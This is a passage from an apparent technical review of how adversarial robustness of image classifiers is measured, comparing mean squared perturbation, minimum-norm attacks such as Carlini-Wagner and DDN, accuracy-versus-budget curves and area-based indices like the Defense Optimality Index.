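| Square of the mean length | 0.36 | 0.518 |
| Mean squared perturbation | 0.36 | 1.828 |
| Square root of the mean squared perturbation | 0.6 | 1.352 |

Model B is ahead by a fifth in mean length and by a factor of five in mean square. The gap comes from an identity:

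mean square = (mean length)² + variance of the lengths

Model A's lengths don't vary. Model B's have a variance of 1.31, which is 72% of its score and comes almost entirely from input 5.

The term "root mean square" is ambiguous for the same reason. Szegedy and colleagues took the square root for each image and then averaged, which gives the mean length divided by √n. On CIFAR-10 images, that would be 0.013 for model B. Averaging the squares over all images before taking the root would give 0.024.

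DeepFool, an early minimum-norm attack, is associated with yet another summary, which divides each perturbation's length by the length of the image itself:

relative distance = (1/N) Σ dᵢ / ‖xᵢ‖₂

Fawzi and colleagues report that the average perturbation that fooled two ImageNet networks was about 100 times smaller than the typical ℓ2 length of a natural image. Such a ratio is easy to grasp, but it depends on how bright the image is. A perturbation of length 0.5 is 1.8% of the length of a CIFAR-10 image whose features all equal 0.5, but 9% of the length of a darker one whose features all equal 0.1.

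### Reasons for squaring

For a single input, the shortest perturbation also has the smallest squared length, so an attack can minimize either one. The square is easier to minimize. The gradient of the length ‖δ‖₂ is δ/‖δ‖₂, which has size 1 however small the perturbation is and is undefined at δ = 0, where many searches start. The gradient of the square is 2δ, which shrinks smoothly to zero as δ does.

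Carlini and Wagner found that gradient descent can make hardly any progress when it minimises the ℓ∞ norm directly, because the norm is not smooth. Suppose one feature has changed by 0.5 and another by slightly less. The norm depends only on the larger change, so gradient descent reduces that one while the other grows. At the next step the other change is larger, and the search can keep alternating between them. They solved the problem by penalising every change above a threshold and lowering the threshold by a tenth after each successful round.

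The squared length of a perturbation is the sum of the squared changes to each feature. If two features change by 0.3 and 0.4, the squared length is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, and the second feature accounts for 64% of it. The unsquared changes don't add up to the length, since their sum is 0.7 and the length is 0.5.

Finally, the mean squared difference between two images was a standard measure in signal processing long before adversarial examples. Engineers who compare image-compression methods usually convert it to decibels, as the peak signal-to-noise ratio. On a 0–1 scale the formula is

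peak signal-to-noise ratio = 10 · log₁₀(1 / mean square per feature)

An ℓ2 perturbation of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image gives a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 40.9 decibels, and a change of 8/255 to every feature gives 30.1. A lower ratio means a larger change. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) mention the link between this ratio and the ℓ2 norm when they explain their choice of ℓ2 in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*.

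All three are good reasons to square the changes within one image, but not to average the squares over a dataset. An evaluator could just as well minimise the squared length for each image and then report the mean length.

### The Carlini–Wagner penalty method

Finding the nearest error is harder than finding the worst point within a budget. A search can enforce a budget by pulling the input back whenever it exceeds it, but no such simple correction can enforce the condition that the model errs. Carlini and Wagner's attack turns that condition into a penalty. Their version aims at a chosen wrong label, but the steps below are for an untargeted attack.

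1. The attacker replaces the condition with a number, g(x′), equal to the correct class's score minus the highest wrong score, or 0 if that difference is negative. It is positive as long as the model is right and reaches 0 when a wrong class catches up.
2. To keep every feature between 0 and 1, the attacker writes feature j as (tanh(wⱼ) + 1)/2 and searches over wⱼ. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, any value of wⱼ gives a valid feature.
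3. For some weight c, the attacker uses gradient descent to minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · g(x′).
4. If the model is still right at the end, the attacker tries a larger c, and otherwise a smaller one. This continues as a binary search, and the attacker keeps the closest error found.
5. The attacker rounds the features to the 256 brightness levels of a real image. If the rounding spoils the result, a further search changes one pixel value at a time to repair it.

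To see the effect of the weight c, suppose the input has one feature and g falls in a straight line from 0.6 to 0 as that feature moves by 0.6. The attacker minimises δ² + c(0.6 − δ), where δ is the distance moved, and the minimum is at δ = c/2. With c = 0.8, the search stops at 0.4, where the model is still right. With c = 1.2, it just reaches the boundary at 0.6, so 1.2 is the smallest weight for which the attack succeeds.

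Larger weights cause no problem in this straight-line case, but on real networks they make the first steps follow whatever direction lowers g fastest, and the search then ends further from the original input than necessary. Carlini and Wagner found that in 70% of cases the smallest successful weight gave a result within 5% of the best result for any weight, and in 98% of cases within 30%. Squaring magnifies these errors, so a length that is 30% too large gives a square that is 69% too large.

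The method is also slow. In their comparison of penalty functions, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of the weight c and took 10,000 gradient steps for each, or 200,000 steps per image. Using one fixed value would be faster, but no single value suits every image. When Rony and colleagues ran the attack on MNIST, the best values ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of more than 65,000.

### Adjusting the radius during the search

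Rony and colleagues avoid the weight. Their attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), uses the gradient only to choose the perturbation's direction and sets its length by a separate rule.

1. The search starts at the original image with a radius of 1.
2. At each step, it computes the gradient of the loss, scales it to a set length and adds it to the current perturbation.
3. If the model already erred at the previous point, the radius shrinks by a fixed fraction γ. If the model was still right, the radius grows by the same fraction.
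4. The search rescales the perturbation so that its length equals the new radius, and clips any feature that has left the range from 0 to 1.
5. After a set number of steps, it returns the closest error it has seen.

Suppose the nearest error is at a radius of 0.6, the search has already found its direction, and γ is 5%. The model is right at the starting point, so the radius first grows to 1.05. It then shrinks by 5% at a time until it reaches 0.597 at step 12, where the model is right again. From there the radius alternately grows and shrinks, and each pair of steps multiplies it by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, a decrease of 0.25%. At step 47 the search finds an error at 0.601.

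Rony and colleagues report that DDN attacked 1,000 ImageNet images in less than 10 minutes, while the Carlini–Wagner attack took over 35 hours and performed worse. DDN was also fast enough to use in training. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with DDN did better on both distance and accuracy than networks with the leading defence of the time. Fooling them took larger perturbations on average, and their accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 was higher (67.6% against 56.1%).

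DDN works only for ℓ2. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* extends the idea to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ with an attack called FMN. Until FMN first makes the model err, it estimates the radius it needs by dividing the remaining score gap by the size of the gradient. It also lets the perturbation be shorter than the radius, because always stretching it to the full radius hinders the search in the other norms, especially the sparse ones. The changes to the radius get smaller over time, so the search settles near the boundary. In a later variant, *HO-FMN* (2024), the radius starts at infinity, so nothing constrains the first steps.

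### The distances are upper bounds

Finding an error at distance 0.7 shows only that the nearest error is at most 0.7 away. A weak attack therefore makes a model look more robust than it is, as it does with accuracy, and the size of the overestimate depends on how well the attack searches. Fawzi and colleagues cite results that the distance to an error in a random direction is larger than the minimal distance by a factor on the order of √n, where n is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10, n is 3,072, so the factor is on the order of 55 in distance and 3,072 in squared distance.

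Evaluators can lower the bound by running several attacks and keeping the shortest successful perturbation for each input, as *Foolbox* recommends:

dᵢ = minₖ ‖δᵢₖ‖₂, with k running over the attacks

This is the counterpart of the per-input worst case for accuracy.

A lower bound on the distance to the nearest error would show how much closer that error could be than the ones attacks find, but good lower bounds are hard to get. Siedel and colleagues tried CLEVER, which samples gradients around an image to estimate how far the image can move before the label could change. The estimate is not guaranteed to be a true lower bound. For the network trained with noise, the average CLEVER score in ℓ∞ was 0.0128, although the attacks had already found errors at an average distance of 0.0102. On 54% of the images, the score was larger than the distance at which an attack had succeeded, so it was not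 a valid lower bound.

### Squared distance in Foolbox and the Boundary Attack

Mean squared distance became common partly through software such as the Foolbox toolbox, which lists it first among its distance measures under the names MeanSquaredDistance and MSE. Foolbox divides each difference by the range of allowed values before squaring, so the result is the same whether pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255.

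Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), from a research group that included Foolbox's developers, used the same quantity to score attacks. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* introduced their Boundary Attack, which needs only the model's final label. It starts from random noise that the model misclassifies and takes small random steps along the edge of the region where the model errs, moving closer to the original image whenever it can. To score each attack, they divided the squared ℓ2 distance by the number of features and took the median over the images, so the "mean" in this score is over features, not images. The table gives their results for two networks, with the equivalent ℓ2 lengths added for comparison.

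| Attack | MNIST score | As ℓ2 length | CIFAR-10 score | As ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 0.042 | 5.7 | 0.000025 | 0.28 |
| DeepFool | 0.0043 | 1.8 | 0.0000058 | 0.13 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.0022 | 1.3 | 0.0000075 | 0.15 |
| Boundary Attack | 0.0036 | 1.7 | 0.0000056 | 0.13 |

The lengths assume that pixel values run from 0 to 1, which seems right because Carlini and Wagner report a mean length of 1.36 for their attack on an MNIST network of the same design. The Boundary Attack comes close to the gradient attacks with far less information. The scores are hard to interpret, though. On CIFAR-10, scores of 0.0000075 and 0.0000056 correspond to lengths of 0.15 and 0.13.

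### Clean errors and failed attacks

Before averaging, the evaluator has to decide what distance to give an input that the model misclassifies from the start, and one on which every attack fails. Foolbox's *FAQ* sets the first distance to 0, without running an attack, and the second to infinity.

The rule for clean errors has a simple effect on the mean:

mean square over all inputs = clean accuracy × mean square over the inputs that the model first gets right

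For model B, the combined score is 0.8 × 2.285 = 1.828. Leaving out the clean error would raise the score by a quarter and hide that error. But a low combined score can result from either low clean accuracy or short distances, and the score alone does not show which.

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000 test images, including any that the model got wrong. In the same paper, they chose 1,000 ImageNet images that the model got right, because errors on unaltered images would have made the distances look artificially small. Their CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of about 80%, and its mean ℓ2 distance for the easiest target class was 0.17. If the misclassified fifth of the images contributed a distance of 0, the mean over the rest was about 0.21.

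If evaluators record a failed attack as an infinite distance, a single failure makes the mean infinite, whereas the median stays finite as long as fewer than half the attacks fail. To keep the mean finite, Siedel and colleagues give each failure the largest distance found on any other image. They had to do this for 4% of the images on an adversarially trained network, and it probably understates the distance for the hardest images. Carlini and Wagner instead average over only the successful attacks.

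Suppose an attack on model B finds the exact distance for every input except input 5, where it fails. The score then depends almost entirely on the rule:

| Treatment of the failure on input 5 | Mean squared perturbation of model B |
|---|---|
| None needed: the attack succeeds at 3.0 | 1.828 |
| Count it as infinity | infinite |
| Use the largest distance found, 0.3 | 0.046 |
| Leave it out | 0.035 |
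| Leave it out, and the clean error too | 0.047 |

Averaging over successes can also make a poor attack look good if the success rate isn't reported too. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner compared several penalty functions, with each attack targeting the hardest wrong label. One function had a mean distance of 2.93 but succeeded on only 18% of the images. The one they eventually chose had a mean of 6.03 and succeeded on all of them. The smaller mean came from the few images on which the weaker attack succeeded.

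### Why a fixed-budget attack gives no useful distance

The fast gradient sign method shows most clearly what goes wrong when an evaluator takes distances from a fixed-budget attack. Because it moves every feature by the full ε, every squared change is ε², and so is the mean over the features:

(1/n) Σ δⱼ² = (1/n) · n · ε² = ε²

The result is the same for a model that fails on every image and for one that never fails.

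Clipping and zero gradients can still cause small differences between models, but these differences don't show how close the nearest error is. With clipping, a black pixel cannot get any darker, so if 80% of an image's pixels are black and the attack would darken half of those, 40% of the pixels don't change and the mean squared perturbation falls to 0.6ε². A feature with a gradient of exactly 0 doesn't move either.

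Mean squared perturbation can rank models in the wrong order. When evaluators compute accuracy under attack, they may keep the original image wherever the attack found no error. If they use the same set of images to compute the mean square, each failed attack contributes 0, and the score becomes ε² times the share of images on which the attack succeeded. A model that fails on 90% of the images then scores 0.9ε², while a more robust model that fails on 30% scores only 0.3ε², even though a larger score is supposed to indicate greater robustness.

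An attack that takes many small steps can measure this distance only if it stops once the model errs. Siedel and colleagues found that the versions of projected gradient descent and AutoAttack in a popular toolbox kept going after the label had changed and used the full budget, which made them unsuitable for measuring distance. They instead wrote a loop that takes one small gradient step at a time, checks the label after each step and stops at the first error. Their ℓ∞ steps were 0.0003, less than a tenth of a brightness level. Larger steps overshoot the boundary and make the distances cluster at multiples of the step size. For ℓ2 they also ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which took about 40 times as long as the loop on the standard network, and kept the smaller of the two distances for each image.

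The sign attack becomes informative again if the evaluator searches for the smallest ε that fools the model on each image, as *Foolbox* does. The mean square is then the average of εᵢ², which depends on the model. This average is still a poor estimate of the minimal ℓ2 distance, because changing every feature equally is rarely the smallest change that causes an error. This is why the sign attack's MNIST score in the Boundary Attack paper is 19 times the Carlini–Wagner score.

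### An attacker with an average budget

Mean squared perturbation also describes an attacker limited by the average change across the dataset instead of the change to each input. The theory uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one collection of points must move to become another. If the clean and perturbed datasets are the same size, each clean point can be matched with a different perturbed point. The squared 2-Wasserstein distance, W₂², is the smallest average squared distance between matched points that any such matching gives. Bai, He and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, allow matches only between points with the same label.

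Pairing each altered input with its own original is one possible matching, and the cheapest matching cannot cost more. Therefore

W₂²(clean data, perturbed data) ≤ (1/N) Σ ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖₂²

The right-hand side is the mean squared perturbation without division by n. The two sides would differ, for example, if an attacker turned two cat pictures in the dataset into each other. Both would have moved a long way, but the dataset as a whole would be unchanged, so W₂ would be 0. The bound is exact when every perturbation is less than half the distance between the two closest images with the same label, because no other pairing can then have a smaller mean squared distance.

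An attacker with an average budget will break the easiest inputs first. Suppose the mean squared budget is 0.1, which is a total of 0.5 for the five inputs. Breaking any input of model A costs 0.36, so the attacker can afford one, and accuracy falls to 80%. Model B already misclassifies input 1, and inputs 2, 3 and 4 cost only 0.14 together. That leaves 0.36, far less than the 9 needed for input 5, so accuracy falls to 20%. (In the full theory the attacker can also move a fraction of an input's probability, which would bring model A down to 72% and model B to about 19%.)

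An attacker needs a mean squared budget of 0.36 to make model A err on every input, and 1.828 for model B. These budgets equal the models' mean squared perturbations, so the metric is the average squared perturbation needed to make a model fail on every input. By that standard B is more robust, but an attacker who only wants many errors needs a much smaller budget against B than against A. The mean perturbation length, without squaring, has a similar interpretation because it bounds the 1-Wasserstein distance in the same way.

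A limit on each input corresponds to the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which depends on the largest move instead of the average. An attacker who stays within ε on every input also has a mean square of at most ε², so at the same nominal budget the average-budget attacker is at least as strong. Bai and colleagues measured the difference on leading networks from RobustBench:

| Norm for each image | Budget | Limit on each image (AutoAttack) | Limit on the average |
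|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 57.66% | 45.46% |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 75.78% | 61.69% |

Average accuracy falls by 12 points for ℓ∞ and 14 for ℓ2. Only the ℓ2 row uses mean squared perturbation in the usual sense, because the ℓ∞ attacker's limit applies to the average squared size of the largest change.

The attack needed a modified loss to lower accuracy to 61.69%. With the ordinary logit-ratio loss, it left an ℓ2 accuracy of 78.69%, which is worse for the attacker than AutoAttack's result under the tighter rule. Bai and colleagues explain that an attacker with a shared budget should leave misclassified images alone and use more of the budget on images far from the decision boundary. Their modified loss is flat once the model errs, so the attack stops perturbing that image. The 61.69% is again only an upper bound.

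Researchers had already used this kind of attacker to design training methods for some years. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) train a network on worst-case perturbations of its training data, letting the whole data distribution move within a Wasserstein ball. For smooth losses, they prove that the method achieves moderate robustness with little extra computation or data, and they can certify this robustness for the population as well as the training sample. According to Bai and colleagues, however, even the papers that justified their training with a limit on the average perturbation tested their networks with a limit on the perturbation of each input.

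Sinha and colleagues replace the limit on average movement with a Lagrangian penalty for each unit of movement. Suppose an attacker gains 1 for each new error and loses 10 for each unit of squared distance. Moving an input a distance d to cause an error is then worthwhile only if 10d² is less than 1, or d is less than 0.316. The attacker therefore moves inputs 2, 3 and 4 of model B and none of model A's, exactly as an attacker with a fixed ℓ2 budget of 0.316 would. An attacker with a limit on average movement also starts with the nearest errors, but how far it gets depends on the model. It reaches errors at a distance of 0.3 on model B and 0.6 on model A, where it exhausts its budget after one input.

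## Reporting accuracy at every perturbation size

At a budget of 0.5, model A gets all five inputs right and model B gets one. Model B scores better on mean squared perturbation, 1.828 to 0.36. Both results follow from the same list of distances, and a plot of accuracy against budget shows how both can be true. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) proposed reporting this whole curve because any single budget is somewhat arbitrary. Accuracy at one budget is a single point on the curve, and average distance is another partial summary of it.

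If dᵢ is the length of the minimal perturbation of input i, the robustness–perturbation curve is

ρ(ε) = (1/N) Σ 1[dᵢ > ε]

The curve starts at the clean accuracy, never rises, and reaches 0 at the largest distance in the dataset. For the two invented models it looks like this:

| Budget ε | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 20% |
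| 0.5 | 100% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 20% |
| 2.9 | 0% | 20% |
| 3.0 | 0% | 0% |

The curves cross at 0.6. Below that budget A is better, and from there up to 3.0 B is.

One run of a minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation size. For fixed-budget attacks, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests a binary search for the smallest successful budget on each image, which takes less computation than repeating the attack at every budget. It also advises extending the horizontal axis until accuracy reaches 0%. Real attacks overestimate the smallest successful perturbation for some images, so a measured curve lies on or above the true one.

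### The two averages as areas

Consider one input with distance d. Its own curve is 1 up to d and 0 after that, so the area under it is d. If each budget has a weight of 2ε, the area becomes the integral of 2ε from 0 to d, which is d². Averaging over the inputs gives two identities:

∫ ρ(ε) dε = (1/N) Σ dᵢ = mean perturbation length

∫ 2ε · ρ(ε) dε = (1/N) Σ dᵢ² = mean squared perturbation

Both integrals run from 0 to infinity, and both identities need exact minimal perturbations. For model A, the curve is a rectangle of height 1 and width 0.6, so the area is 0.6 and the weighted area is 0.6² = 0.36. Model B's curve has four steps:

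| Range of ε | Accuracy | Area | Area weighted by 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 80% | 0.08 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 60% | 0.06 | 0.018 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 40% | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| 0.3 to 3.0 | 20% | 0.54 | 1.782 |
| Total | | 0.72 | 1.828 |

The last step, where only input 5 survives, supplies 75% of the plain area and 97% of the weighted one.

The weights reflect how likely each perturbation budget is assumed to be. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) starts from a general definition of robustness as expected performance over a probability distribution of perturbation sizes. Accuracy at a fixed ε assumes that the attacker has exactly that budget. If every budget from 0 to 3 is equally likely, the expected accuracy is the area under the accuracy curve divided by 3, which is 20% for A and 24% for B. Mean squared perturbation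 corresponds to a probability that grows in proportion to the budget, a distribution that few people who report the measure would choose deliberately. Three-quarters of the attackers then have budgets above 1.5, and the expected accuracies are 0.36/9 = 4% for A and 1.828/9 = 20% for B.

### What the mean square implies about accuracy

Someone who knows only the mean squared perturbation can still limit the robust accuracy from above. Every input with a distance greater than ε adds more than ε² to the sum of squares, and no input adds less than 0. Therefore

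ρ(ε) ≤ mean squared perturbation / ε²

This is a form of Markov's inequality. It uses the full squared length, so a value per feature has to be multiplied by n first. It still holds when an attack overestimates the distances, because that only makes the right-hand side larger.

The bound is usually loose:

| Budget ε | Bound for A | True value for A | Bound for B | True value for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
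| 0.5 | none | 100% | none | 20% |
| 1 | 36% | 0% | none | 20% |
| 2 | 9% | 0% | 46% | 20% |
| 2.9 | 4% | 0% | 22% | 20% |

"None" means that the formula gives more than 100%, which happens at every budget below the square root of the mean square, which is 1.352 for model B. The bound is nearly exact for B at 2.9 because one input just beyond that distance contributes almost all of the mean square.

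Without squares, the same argument gives an upper bound on accuracy equal to the mean perturbation length divided by ε. For the two CIFAR-10 networks that Siedel and colleagues compared, the mean ℓ∞ distances give bounds of 17% and 33% at ε = 8/255, while the measured accuracies were 0% and 1.4%.

In the other direction, the mean square guarantees almost nothing about accuracy. Suppose a model misclassifies 99 of 100 unaltered images, and changing its answer on the last one takes a perturbation of length 13.5. Its mean squared perturbation is 1.82, about the same as model B's, but its accuracy is at most 1%.

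### Crossings between real models

In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) tested small convolutional networks with the same architecture but different training. The table shows their CIFAR-10 accuracies under ℓ∞ attacks, converted from error rates.

| Training | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
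| On adversarial examples | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| With a provably robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| For large margins, with adversarial examples | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| For large margins in several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Among the four defences, training on adversarial examples ranks first at a perturbation budget of one brightness level, third at four and last at eight. All three budgets are within the range that papers on CIFAR-10 normally use. Yet Risse and colleagues found that, of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for only one budget and five for a few arbitrarily chosen budgets.

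They also prove that testing a few more budgets cannot, in general, establish which classifier is more robust. For any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, there are a dataset and two classifiers such that the first classifier is more accurate under attack at every budget on one list and the second at every budget on the other. The construction puts all the data on a line, with the first classifier's boundary at −d and the second's at d. Inputs of one class lie to the left of −d and inputs of the other class to the right of d, so both classifiers are always right on unaltered data. The left-hand inputs are close only to the first boundary and the right-hand inputs only to the second. Moving the left-hand inputs therefore changes the first classifier's accuracy curve without affecting the second's at the budgets in question, and the curves can be made to cross as often as the lists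 require. Real classifiers may not behave like this, but the definition of robustness allows it.

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) found that the curves of accuracy against perturbation size cross for some of the eight CIFAR-10 models they tested, and they recommended such curves as the main way to report results. Two of the models, PGD-AT and TRADES, were trained with different versions of adversarial training. PGD-AT has higher clean accuracy, 87.3% compared with 84.9%. Under an iterative gradient attack at the usual budget of 8/255, TRADES is more accurate, with 56.8% compared with 48.3%. TRADES is still ahead at 0.05 (about 13/255) but behind at 0.15 (about 38/255), so the two curves cross at least twice, once below the usual budget and once above it.

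Another pair of real models shows that accuracy at one budget and typical distance can give different rankings. Under the same attack, a randomised ensemble called RSE has a median ℓ∞ distance of 0.018, and Convex, a network with certified training, has 0.016. But at 8/255, Convex gets 34.3% right and RSE gets 23.5%. The median is the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%, so RSE is more accurate around that point. Its accuracy then drops faster, and the two curves cross somewhere between 5/255 and 8/255.

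### The Defense Optimality Index

Curves that cross don't give a ranking, and a leaderboard needs one number per model. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) derives this number from the area under the curve. The calculation has four steps, all under one chosen norm.

1. Several minimum-norm attacks run on every model, and each input keeps the shortest distance that any of them found on that model.
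2. For each input, the evaluator takes the largest of these distances over all the models in the pool. Together, these maxima describe an imaginary model that is as robust on every input as the best real model for that input. Scionis and colleagues call its curve the defense frontier.
3. The evaluator computes the area under each model's curve and under the frontier, up to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero.
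4. The Defense Optimality Index is the model's area divided by the frontier's area.

With only models A and B in the pool, the frontier distances are 0.6 for the first four inputs and 3.0 for the fifth, so they average 1.08. The index is 0.6/1.08 = 56% for A and 0.72/1.08 = 67% for B.

No model's distance on any input can exceed the frontier's, so stopping the integral where the frontier reaches zero leaves out none of any model's area. Each area therefore equals the model's mean perturbation length. The index divides that mean by a constant shared by all models in the pool, so it always ranks models in the same order as the mean does. It adds a scale from 0 to 1 and a careful search for the distances to the older summary.

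This also answers part of the objection that the index depends on the pool. If a third model with a distance of 3.0 on every input joined A and B, their scores would fall to 20% and 24%, but B would still be ahead of A. The pool affects the scores but not the order, provided the attacks and images stay the same. Scores from different pools are not comparable, and a model's score can fall because someone else has built a better model. Scionis and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation and have released a fixed reference pool to limit its effect.

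### Thirty defences across budgets and norms

Scionis and colleagues applied the method to 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet defences, with 1,000 images for each. Their largest attack ensemble used up to 12,000 forward and backward passes. It comes close to AutoAttack or improves on it for most of the standard budgets.

The models' ranking by accuracy under AutoAttack changed across the ten budgets tested. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. Some of this movement is probably noise. A score from 1,000 images has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and where several models have similar accuracies, a few images can move one of them several places.

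Some of the differences are much too large for that explanation. The next table compares accuracy at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 with the index for the same norm. Labels such as C8 and C9 come from the paper, and the ranks are among the 20 CIFAR-10 defences.

| Model | Norm in training | Accuracy at 0.5 | Rank | Index | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C11 | ℓ2 | 77.1% | 1 | 82.0% | 1 |
| C19 | ℓ∞ | 70.3% | 5 | 59.5% | 8 |
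| C6 | ℓ∞ | 62.7% | 13 | 54.2% | 16 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 62.2% | 14 | 73.9% | 3 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 58.9% | 15 | 60.4% | 7 |

C8's accuracy at the standard budget is eight points lower than C19's, but an attacker has to move C8's inputs about a quarter further on average. C8 ranks 14th by accuracy and third by the size of the perturbation needed, though both rankings use the same norm and set of attacks.

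Changing the norm moves models even more. These are ranks by the index:

| Model | Norm in training | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| C16 | ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| C12 | ℓ∞ | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

C6 ranks first under ℓ∞ but is in the lower half under every other norm. Training for a norm helps most under that norm, but it doesn't determine how a model ranks under the others. C12 was also trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, and it never ranks below eighth. The ImageNet rankings vary less between norms, with I4, I9 and I10 in the top four under all four norms.

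Changing the norm can reverse which of two classifiers is more robust, even when both are linear. Göpfert and colleagues prove that for any one linear classifier, switching norms multiplies every distance by the same factor, so its curve stretches or shrinks without changing shape, but the factor depends on the classifier. Suppose one linear classifier uses a single feature of a CIFAR-10 image, and an attacker must change that feature by 0.1 to change the prediction. The distance is 0.1 in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Another classifier uses all 3,072 features equally, and an attacker must change each by 0.01. Its ℓ∞ distance is only 0.01, but its ℓ2 distance is 0.55. The first classifier is therefore ten times as robust as the second under ℓ∞, while the second is more than five times as robust as the first under ℓ2. With curved boundaries, the shape of the curve can change too. Göpfert and colleagues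 place points around a parabola so that all have an ℓ2 distance of 1 but different ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances, so the ℓ2 curve drops in one step while the others descend gradually.

Readers often see accuracy under attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 alongside mean squared perturbation, which uses the ℓ2 norm by definition. If the two metrics rank models differently, the cause may be the difference in norms, not the averaging.

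### An area still needs choices

Most area measures require the evaluator to choose a range of budgets instead of a single one. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for world models (networks that predict how an environment will respond to actions), plots task performance against a chosen set of budgets and divides the area under the curve by the width of the range. For models A and B, this gives 100% and 44% over budgets up to 0.5, but 20% and 24% over budgets up to 3. A scores higher for every upper limit below 2.4. If the evaluator weights the area by 2ε, as mean squared perturbation does, B overtakes A at a limit of about 1.3. The upper limit and the weighting therefore both affect which model scores higher, and neither has an obvious correct value. Scionis and colleagues avoid an arbitrary limit by extending the range to the frontier's last surviving image, but they still weight all budgets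 equally, including ones far larger than anyone expects an attacker to use.

The area also depends on clean accuracy, where the curve starts. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) object in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that this makes comparisons between models with different clean accuracies unfair. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) corrects for this by using the average relative loss of accuracy over a range, which runs from 0 (no loss) towards −1. Over a range from 0 to 3, model A scores −0.8 and model B −0.7. But this measure ignores clean errors. The classifier that labels every image "cat" loses no accuracy at any budget, so it gets a perfect 0 even though only 10% of its answers are right.

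Without the correction, the same classifier scores even better, because its accuracy stays at 10% at every perturbation size, which makes the area under its curve, its mean length and its mean square all infinite. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for certified robustness. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image, takes the most common answer, and calculates a radius within which, with high confidence, that answer cannot change. The average of these radii is the area under the certified accuracy curve. The paper shows that a classifier with one constant answer can reach any average radius, given enough noisy copies. Of ten papers it reviews that claimed the best results so far with customised models, seven based the claim on the average radius alone, without higher certified accuracy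 at every radius. On CIFAR-10, the newer training methods beat simple training on noisy images only at larger radii and have lower clean accuracy.

One remedy is to count only accuracy above chance. McCoppin and colleagues describe an earlier measure, ARA, which is the area between a model's curve and the flat line of a random guesser, so the "cat" classifier scores zero. Their own measure, expected viable performance, counts the area only up to the budget at which accuracy first drops below a user-set threshold τ. With τ at 50%, model A scores 0.6 and model B scores 0.14, because input 5 no longer counts once most of the others have failed. With τ at 20%, B scores 0.72 and A still scores 0.6.

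The best model depends on this threshold as well. McCoppin and colleagues compared four CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, one trained ordinarily and three trained against ℓ2 perturbations of different sizes. At thresholds above about 95%, the ordinary network scored highest. Between 85% and 95%, the network with the smallest training budget, 0.25, scored highest, and at lower thresholds, networks with larger training budgets did. The measure replaces a choice of budget with a choice of minimum accuracy. That can be an improvement, since the operator of a mail-sorting system may know what error rate would make the system not worth using but not know an attacker's budget.

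### Do the crossings matter?

Fixed budgets can still be defended on the grounds that accuracy curves mostly cross at perturbation sizes of little interest, and there is some evidence for this. PGD-AT regains its lead over TRADES only at a budget well above 8/255. Scionis and colleagues looked for pairs whose order flips beyond the usual budget and reported only one under ℓ∞.

Their own tables suggest that there are more relevant crossings. Under ℓ∞, C4 and C19 both have 67.8% accuracy at 8/255 against AutoAttack and C6 has 66.5%, but C6 has a clearly higher index, 87.7% compared with 83.8% and 83.7%. A model that is behind at one budget but ahead in total area must be ahead at some other budget. On ImageNet, I3 has the highest accuracy of the ten models at 4/255, by a single image, but is only fourth by the index. The tables do not show whether these crossings lie above or below the usual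 budget. The CIFAR-10 results of Risse and colleagues, and the pair RSE and Convex, include crossings below 8/255, where the reply fails.

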